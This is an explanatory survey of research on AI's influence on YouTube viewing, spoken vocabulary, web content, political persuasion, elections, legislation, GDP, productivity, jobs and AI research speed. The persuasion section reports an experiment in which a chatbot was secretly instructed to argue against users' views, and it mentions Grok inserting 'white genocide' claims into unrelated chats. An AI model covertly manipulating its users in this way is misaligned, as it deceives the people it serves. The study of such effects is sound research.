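A chat log can't show what its user would have done without the AI. Researchers studying YouTube came closer to showing this by having automated accounts copy a real person's viewing and then switch to following YouTube's recommendations. The rest of the evidence on information and politics ranges from similar experiments to simple counts of AI-written pages.

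### YouTube's recommendations and viewers' choices

Critics have long accused YouTube's recommendation algorithm of leading people to extreme political videos. Viewing records can't show whether the critics are right, because what people watch depends on both what the algorithm offers and what they choose. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two influences in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

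The researchers took 125 real viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a large panel of American desktop users. Most came from people who watched far-right videos, although such people are rare in the panel. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos. This learning phase gave YouTube the same evidence about each bot's tastes.

In the observation phase, a control bot watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three bots followed fixed rules. One always played the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

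The researchers scored each video by its channel's political leaning, with zero as the centre and higher scores further to the right. They then subtracted the score of a rule-following bot's videos from that of the control bot's videos. A positive gap means the real person watched more right-leaning videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

The gap was positive under all three rules. In a regression that controlled for what the person had watched in the learning phase, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, or between 0.2 and 0.6 of a standard deviation. Each far-right video in the learning phase added 0.002 to 0.003. The gap was therefore small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Another experiment, with far-left viewers, gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude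 that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The subtraction measures the user's effect, as subtracting the AI's solo score of 2 from the joint score of 10 does in the report example. Measuring the algorithm's effect would require an equivalent of the user's solo score, which this study lacks because the control bot copied choices that a real person had made with YouTube's recommendations on the screen. The results show that people's choices made their viewing more partisan than the recommendations alone would have, but they don't show what people would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations.

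The method also can't detect slow changes in taste, because bots have no tastes. If years of recommendations had led someone to like far-right videos, the control bot would reproduce that preference and the study would count it as the person's own. Earlier studies that followed real viewers for many months found no average increase in their consumption of radical videos, which is some evidence against such a change. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories left out viewing on mobile phones.

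The findings apply only to the algorithm YouTube has used since 2019. YouTube said the changes it made that year cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. If that figure is right, YouTube has considerable performative power over political viewing, even if its current recommendations are mild.

### ChatGPT's vocabulary in human speech

Changes in vocabulary are easier to detect than changes in taste. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" far more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in podcasts. They kept only unscripted conversations, so that speakers wouldn't be reading out a chatbot's text. The current version of the study covers 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000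 hours of speech.

One study applied the synthetic control method, which is often used to compare countries, to words. It estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using other words whose frequency had changed in the same way over the six years before ChatGPT's release.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Education and business podcasts showed a less certain rise of about 30%, and sports podcasts showed none. The researchers repeated the calculation for 100 comparison words, and none differed from its estimate as sharply as "delve" did.

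Other words show a similar pattern. Of the 36 that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their comparison words and 8 became less common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on various earlier dates.

The estimate assumes that ChatGPT did not change how often people use the comparison words. If it made them 10% more common, the true effect on "delve" would be 58% (1.44 × 1.1 = 1.58). If it made them 10% less common, the true effect would be 30%. A speaker who takes up "delve" may say "explore" less often, so the researchers excluded from the comparison the 20 words closest in meaning to each word they studied. They also used only comparison words that ChatGPT uses neither unusually often nor unusually rarely. These precautions make the assumption more plausible, but nobody can verify it, because ChatGPT could have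 changed how people use almost any word.

Someone who has never used ChatGPT may pick up "delve" from a colleague who has. The podcast figures include that spread because they compare words, while a comparison of users with non-users would miss it.

An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots can directly change how people speak. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The test came minutes after the game, so it provides little evidence about whether the change lasts.

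Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to about 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. By then, people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. If speakers now avoid "delve" because it sounds like ChatGPT, that is also an effect of ChatGPT. Averaging over the whole period would partly cancel the rise against the fall and understate how much ChatGPT had changed people's speech.

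### How much of the web AI has written

The most widely quoted figures on AI and information measure how much AI-written text is online. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026, in the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) put the share at about 35% of newly published websites in mid-2025, in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. The marketing firm Graphite reports a share of 50% for new articles, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate the share at 24% of pages in all languages, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

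| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 from a detector | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | Same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph is AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Most of the text is AI-generated | 50% |
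| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text, corrected for detector errors | 24% |

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing old pages with new ones. If 30% of web pages appeared after ChatGPT's release and AI wrote 35% of those, AI would have written about 10% of all pages. This is only an illustration, because the Pew Research Center could find a publication date for just 10–15% of the pages in its samples, and dated pages may not be typical.

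The age of pages also helps explain why some trends appear to conflict. Graphite finds that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that AI's share of all pages has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. Both can be true because, if half of new articles come from AI every year, its share of the total keeps rising towards half as new articles join the old ones.

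The type of page also affects the figure. Graphite has the strictest definition of AI writing but the highest figure, probably because it counts only articles and lists, which many companies publish cheaply to attract visitors from search engines.

Detectors introduce another difference, because they miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If a detector catches a fraction *c* of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction *w* of human ones, then

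True share = (flagged share − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages is about 10% if the detector catches 80% of them, but about 21% if it catches only 40%.

Visokay and colleagues make a more detailed correction of this kind, using separate error rates for different languages and types of site. They estimate that 33% of English-only pages contain AI text, about three times the figure from Bestvater and colleagues, although both studies drew on the same web archive and used the same detector. The correction may explain part of the gap. The choice of text may explain another part, because Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard elements and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

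None of these figures measures how much of what people read is AI text. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant. The top tier has about 4% of pages, but someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time there. The bottom tier has 38% of pages and would get 21% of that person's time. Across these two tiers, AI's share is 26% if every page counts equally and 18% if pages are weighted by time spent. Real readers don't follow links at random, so the 18% doesn't measure readership either. Graphite did not measure traffic, but suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones.

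The amount of AI text on the web does not show how much influence AI has had. A dog-walking service that used AI to describe its prices might have published the same information without it. Dolezal and colleagues looked for wider effects by testing whether the web had changed in the months when AI text was more common. Pages had become more similar in meaning and more positive in tone. The researchers found no significant fall in factual accuracy, although three quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed they were seeing more errors. These are correlations over 33 months in which AI text was increasing, so anything else that changed steadily over that period could also have produced them.

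### What persuasion experiments have measured

Experiments provide better evidence about influence on political opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

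| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

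The AI also changed what people did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group's, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable in a follow-up after about four and a half months.

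These results describe what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied how much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use. They built a chatbot similar to the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used a normal version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

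In a study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. To make these figures easier to interpret, they treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

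The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Having so few chances to persuade people explains only part of why it had less effect than the open conversation. After adjusting for users who never encountered the subject, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

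Timing probably also contributes to the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey, so their effect had time to fade.

Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot pushed its views harder would persuade more people but would be easier to catch. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and the press soon reported it.

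### From one conversation to an election

To estimate the effect on an election, we need to know how many voters the AI reaches, how many of them it persuades, how much of that persuasion lasts until election day, and how much of it the other side undoes. We then need to compare the result with the margin of victory.

Suppose a million people vote and candidate A is on course to lose to candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000. A needs slightly more than 5,000 of B's voters to switch, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. A's campaign could run a chatbot that openly argues for A, or a company that favours A could secretly instruct its popular chatbot to argue for A.

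The table uses the effects that Velez and colleagues measured. It counts only B's voters, because participants in the experiment received arguments against their existing views. It assumes that 14% of the open conversations' effect lasts until election day, the fraction that Hackenburg and colleagues found remaining after several months. It also assumes that B's campaign has a similar chatbot that reaches 15,000 of A's voters.

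| | A's campaign chatbot | Secretly instructed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| B's voters reached | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Average effect | 21 points | 1 point |
| Votes won at first | 5,250 | 1,000 |
| Votes left on election day | 735 | 1,000 |
| Votes lost to B's chatbot | 441 | – |
| Net votes won | 294 | 1,000 |
| Change in the margin | 588 | 2,000 |

Neither chatbot changes the winner here. The secret instruction gains more votes, despite its tiny effect per person, because it reaches more people and keeps working until the end. The 1-point figure is already an average over everyone who had the covert version, including those who never discussed the subject with it, so reducing it again for low exposure would be a mistake. It is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from a loss of 1,600 votes to a gain of 3,700.

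The result for the campaign chatbot depends heavily on timing. If all its conversations took place the day before the vote and B's campaign had no time to respond, A would keep the full 5,250 votes and win by 500. If the same 25,000 conversations took place several months earlier, A would lose by more than 9,000.

The number of voters reached is the least certain input. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. This percentage doesn't measure how many people had such conversations. If they occurred at random, someone who had 100 conversations during a campaign would have a 40% chance of at least one about the election. The real chance for most people is probably much lower, because a minority with a strong interest in politics likely has many of these conversations.

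The effects in the table are also probably too high for a real election. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent race. The researchers paid participants, whereas a campaign would have to persuade B's supporters to talk to its chatbot. The calculation also leaves out interference. A voter who changes their mind may persuade a friend, and news of a secret instruction could lose A more votes than the instruction won.

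### Dividing the result between the AI and the campaign

Suppose A's campaign holds its conversations on the last day and wins by 500 votes. If neither the chatbot nor the campaign could have won any of the 5,250 votes alone, the effect of each is 5,250 votes and the election win. As with Allen's picture, the Shapley value divides the votes equally among the necessary parties, so it depends only on how many we count. The chatbot and the campaign get 2,625 votes each, or 1,750 each if we also count the chatbot's developer.

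The AI's effect is smaller if the campaign would otherwise have hired people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, canvassers were a little more than half as persuasive as the AI. If that ratio also held for votes, canvassers who had the same 25,000 conversations would have won about 2,800 votes. The AI's effect compared with canvassers is then about 2,450 votes, though A would still have lost with canvassers instead of the AI. But a campaign might not find enough canvassers for 25,000 conversations in one day, in which case the realistic comparison is with canvassers who had fewer conversations.

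When both campaigns use equally good chatbots, the effects can cancel out. Each chatbot might win 5,250 votes from the other side, leaving the result the same as it would be without chatbots. Removing one chatbot would still change the margin by 10,500 votes. A study that measured only whether AI changed the winner would find no effect, even though 10,500 people had changed their votes.

Control over the outcome is divided among the campaign, the voters and the developer. The campaign chooses the message and the audience and can stop the conversations. The voters make the final choice. The developer can prevent its model from being used to argue for candidate A, or for any candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign depends on the same few models, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions those models can be used to defend. The companies would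 hold that power even if they treated all campaigns equally.

When a company secretly instructs a chatbot to influence voters, the voters are the chatbot's users. Dividing the result between "the AI" and "its users" would then omit the company, which has the most control.

### AI in laws and official decisions

Almost all the evidence on laws and official decisions consists of reports that somebody used AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that US congressional staff draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that House lawyers complain these drafts take longer to correct than to write. The OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* (2026) classifies the episode as an AI incident because of the disruption and legal risk.

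The amount of the AI's wording in the final law would be a poor measure of its effect on these bills. The lawyers might replace every sentence but keep an exemption that the AI suggested and the staff had never considered. AI could also affect bills written without it, if correcting AI drafts leaves the lawyers less time for them.

Official practice varies, even within one government. The UK's Cabinet Office (2026) told Parliament in May that officials mostly use AI to check and criticise draft legislation, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text. HM Treasury (2026) said in April that it uses AI in preparing policy but not in drafting legislation. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts legislation, is testing AI, according to its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026). The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to help write new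 laws and review existing ones. Its government estimates that this will speed up lawmaking by 70%, according to IE University's *AI to draft legislation?*

AI can have more influence before drafting starts. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British review of the water industry that received more than 50,000 public responses. An AI tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. If the tool had merged an unusual objection into a broader theme, ministers might never have learned of it. This would be agenda control, even though people made every later decision.

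Unlike most official uses of AI, this one would be easy to test. Officials could ask people who had not seen the AI's themes to summarize a random sample of the responses, then compare their summary with the AI's. To see whether the differences mattered, they could randomly assign policy advisers to read one summary or the other and check whether the two groups made different recommendations.

Private use by senior officials is much harder to study. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. But when AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group that published *Could AI Chatbots Influence Governments*, filed a freedom of information request, his ministry replied that he does not use them "in his capacity as Digital Minister". A register of official AI use would therefore not include those hours.

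## Evidence on economic outcomes

Companies report what they spend on AI, so economists can track it more closely than anyone can track AI's use in government. People use the figures to support three claims: that AI spending is a certain share of GDP, that it accounts for a certain share of growth, and that AI caused output that would not otherwise exist.

Suppose GDP rises from 1,000 to 1,020 in a year, while spending on AI rises from 30 to 40. AI spending is about 4% of GDP, and its increase of 10 makes up half of GDP growth. Neither figure shows how much lower GDP would have been without AI. If companies would otherwise have spent the extra 10 on warehouses, GDP might have grown just as much. If AI helped workers elsewhere produce another 15, its effect would be larger than the spending on it suggests, but the statistics would count that 15 as part of whatever those workers made.

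### How AI gets a share of growth

Statisticians calculate a component's contribution to growth by multiplying its initial share of GDP by its growth rate. In the example, AI spending starts at 3% of GDP and grows by a third, so it contributes 1 percentage point of the 2% growth. The components' contributions add up to total growth because the method only sorts the increase by type of spending.

American quarterly growth figures are usually annualised, which means they are calculated as if the quarter's pace lasted a year. A component that makes up 1.5% of GDP and grows by 8% in one quarter contributes about 1.5% × 8 × 4 = 0.48 percentage points to annualised growth.

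GDP counts only what a country produces, but investment includes everything companies buy, wherever it was made, so statisticians subtract imports. If companies spent 6 of the extra 10 in the example on foreign chips, AI's net contribution would be 4, or 20% of growth instead of 50%.

When an American company buys a foreign AI chip, the price is added to investment and subtracted as an import, so US GDP doesn't change. The import would lower GDP only if the company would otherwise have bought something American, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) points out that imports of AI equipment have few domestic substitutes. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) nonetheless describes AI investment as holding growth back, and reports an analysts' estimate that these imports took about 1.5 points off American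 growth in the third quarter of 2026.

According to Econbrowser, AI investment and AI imports were about equal in that quarter's revised figures, so AI's net contribution was close to zero. This estimate may be too low. Kommersant links the surge in imports to tariffs due in December, and companies that buy equipment early may store it. Stored equipment counts as inventories, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) found that inventories made the biggest difference from the previous quarter. Subtracting all the imports from AI investment would then remove some equipment that was never counted in AI investment.

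### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

No official category covers AI alone, so researchers add up categories that include it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve Board staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), counts software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment. It then subtracts net imports of computers and parts, scaled down because some imports go to consumers. Axios (2026) reports the results for two quarters.

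Two other studies cover the first nine months of 2025. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) measured AI-related investment for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *Signal Briefing* (2026) gives that study's figure before imports are subtracted. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) subtracted imports of technology.

| Period | Estimate by | Points of growth before subtracting imports | After |
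|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | Rubinton and Patro | 0.97 | – |
| January–September 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | – | about 0.4 |
| October–December 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| January–March 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 | 0.73 |

In the last of these quarters, the economy grew by 2.1%, and AI accounted for 56% of that growth before subtracting imports and 35% after. In the quarter before, subtracting imports removed most of AI's contribution.

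Estimates of AI's contribution to growth also depend on what is counted. ING (2026) calculates that all information-processing equipment, software and data centres accounted for 50% of American growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Leaving out items such as photocopiers and medical instruments lowers this to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36%. ING settles on about a third, because some of the remaining computers and software are unrelated to AI.

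A share of growth can also be large because the rest of the economy is weak. ING cites the economist Jason Furman's calculation that technology investment accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, when other sectors were struggling. In the first quarter of that year, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% while technology investment added 0.3 percentage points after subtracting imports, so its share of growth would be minus 50%. Percentage points are therefore a safer measure of its contribution than a share of growth.

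Carpinelli and colleagues also counted what technology industries produce instead of what companies invest. This raised technology's share of growth in the first half of 2025 to about 40%, partly because output includes services sold from existing data centres. But these industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, could in principle settle the definitions with a satellite account. Such an account gathers activity from many industries and reports its share of GDP, as the Bureau has done for the digital economy (10% in 2022). *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains how an account for AI might work but gives no estimate. The Bureau's detailed product tables have no category for AI alone. New government surveys would take many years, so the Bureau would probably have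 to rely on companies' financial accounts or data from private firms.

### AI GDP

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island, which buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. They define "AI GDP" as the island's GDP and estimate that it was about $250 billion for the United States in 2025.

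| Component, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train and develop models | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour in AI services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI GDP is less than 1% of GDP in an economy of about $30 trillion. They convert estimates of electricity use into hours of chip time, and then into $219 billion of computing at rental prices. They assume that half of this computing goes to training and half to answering users, and that providers charge users 1.5 times the cost of answering them. Changing these assumptions affects the total but not its order of magnitude. AI GDP would be about $268 billion if 70% of the computing went to answering users, or about $306 billion if providers instead charged twice the cost.

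The quality adjustment matters far more. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality, as measured by benchmarks, falls by 94% a year. Suppose a company sells 10 answers for $1 each in one year and 400 equally good answers for 6 cents each in the next. Its revenue rises from $10 to $24, but its output is 40 times as large.

By Korinek and McKelvey's index, real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year, from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025 at 2023 prices. The 2025 figure is roughly the size of the American economy, but nobody would have bought so much AI output at 2023 prices. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and they present the index as a measure of productive capacity. It could give early warning if AI begins to replace labour widely.

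AI GDP leaves out most of what people do with AI. If a consultant pays $5 for AI services and can charge $100 more for a report, AI GDP includes only the $5. It also leaves out any benefit to users beyond the price, although it includes the computing behind free chatbots. It cannot show who controls the money, because it counts the return on chips as part of the AI economy even though that income goes to the people and companies that own the chips.

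### What the money would otherwise have done

None of these accounts measures users' contribution to the output separately. A satellite account and AI GDP would both measure AI's presence in the economy, and growth contributions would measure how that presence changed. To estimate the effect of AI spending, we also need to know what would have replaced it.

Some AI investment appears to have displaced other investment. ING notes that other business investment fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, up to early 2026. According to Fortune (2026), spending on computer and communications equipment rose by 61% in the last quarter of 2025, while spending on other equipment fell by 17%. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that data centres are taking construction workers from other projects and driving up the price of computers. High interest rates or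 tariffs could also have reduced other investment, so these patterns don't prove displacement. But if a data centre employs builders who would otherwise have built a factory, its measured contribution to growth overstates its actual effect.

AI spending can also have effects that the contributions don't include. Rising technology shares have made their owners richer, and ING estimates that this adds about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44% of GDP. ING attributes the entire $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since late 2022 to AI. This assumes that those assets would not have grown at all in three and a half years without AI, so the estimate is almost certainly too high.

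### Productivity

The strongest causal evidence comes from studies of particular tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer-support agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. *The effects of generative AI on high-skilled work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised trials and found that developers who used an early coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

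Such gains are hard to find in national figures. Axios reports an analysis by Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe. American output per hour rose by 2.5% over the past year, compared with an average of 1.6% a year over two decades. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use AI heavily than in others, but this was already true before the pandemic. Tedeschi attributes the recent surge mainly to more intensive use of existing factories, hotels and computers. AI could still have caused part of this increase in use, since demand for AI is one reason to run servers for longer.

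Soto and colleagues also find that productivity trends have stayed fairly consistent across industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. They suggest that speeding up one task may not speed up a firm if another step holds up the work. For example, if writing code takes a fifth of a project's time and AI halves that time, the project becomes only 10% shorter, and it doesn't become shorter at all if the code then waits for a reviewer.

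Trials are also becoming harder to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in February that some software developers in its study avoided working without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably underestimated the benefit. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have added to the problem.

Surveys avoid that difficulty, but they rely on people's own judgment. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that respondents typically believed AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This gap may arise because people use the time they save on work that was barely worth doing.

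### Jobs

Studies of employment disagree partly because they compare different groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, so a general slump at technology companies can't explain the result. A change that affected only the exposed occupations still could, such as firms cutting back after hiring too many programmers in 2021. The 13% is a relative difference between groups, which can grow even if the total number of jobs stays the same.

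Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. They found almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. This design can miss jobs that employers never created. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers through slower hiring, not layoffs.

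Counts of layoffs attributed to AI rely on employers' stated reasons, which may not be the real ones, because mentioning AI can please investors but put off future staff. ING reports that American employers gave AI as the reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired and lists AI as a possible cause.

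The expected number of jobs here comes from extending the old trend, so the gap between expected and actual jobs depends on the trend's slope. In a workforce of 50 million, lowering the expected growth rate by half a percentage point a year would remove about 1.5 million expected jobs over six years. The actual fall of 700,000 and the contrast with other jobs don't depend on the trend. These figures are good evidence that something has happened to white-collar work in particular.

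The evidence doesn't show that AI caused the fall in hiring. The fall began about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few businesses relied on it, and it followed a hiring boom and a steep rise in interest rates. Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. That would be an effect of beliefs about AI, and it could occur even where nobody uses AI. Comparing similar employers that adopted AI at different times would help identify the effect of using it, as long as the early adopters were not already planning to hire fewer people.

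### Bans and outages

Italy provided an early natural experiment in 2023, when its data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks.

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe after Italy blocked ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, as people in Italy turned to tools for getting around the block. Their later analysis of over 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), had more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

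*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao) found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. This shows that some investors were using ChatGPT, but not that they would trade less if it didn't exist, because outages last hours instead of weeks. Someone who waits two hours for ChatGPT to come back may finish the same work that evening. Hourly records would then show a large effect and daily records would show none.

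Both kinds of event show the effect of suddenly losing AI, which can differ from the effect of never having had it. A failure at one company also provides little evidence about AI in general if its customers can switch to a rival.

### AI research as a test case

AI now does a large part of the work in AI companies, which makes them a good place to test whether AI's presence predicts its effect. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

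METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index of test scores, rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing it gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

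The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, or 38% of current progress. The 38% excludes whatever AI contributed to the old pace, and Anthropic's staff were already using AI in 2024. The 80% is also a judgment that outsiders can't fully check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

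The size of the speed-up still matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold tied to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is progress twice as fast as before, if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, believed Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

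Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to the report's figures, cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI nevertheless wrote over 75% of production code, and the share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

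More code does not necessarily mean faster research. In a note from July, METR (2026) suggests that AI code may be wordier than human code, and that AI may speed people up most on low-stakes code they would never have written before, which might be only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. Experiments also take computing time. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for results and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar guess, that researchers working four times as fast would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.75.

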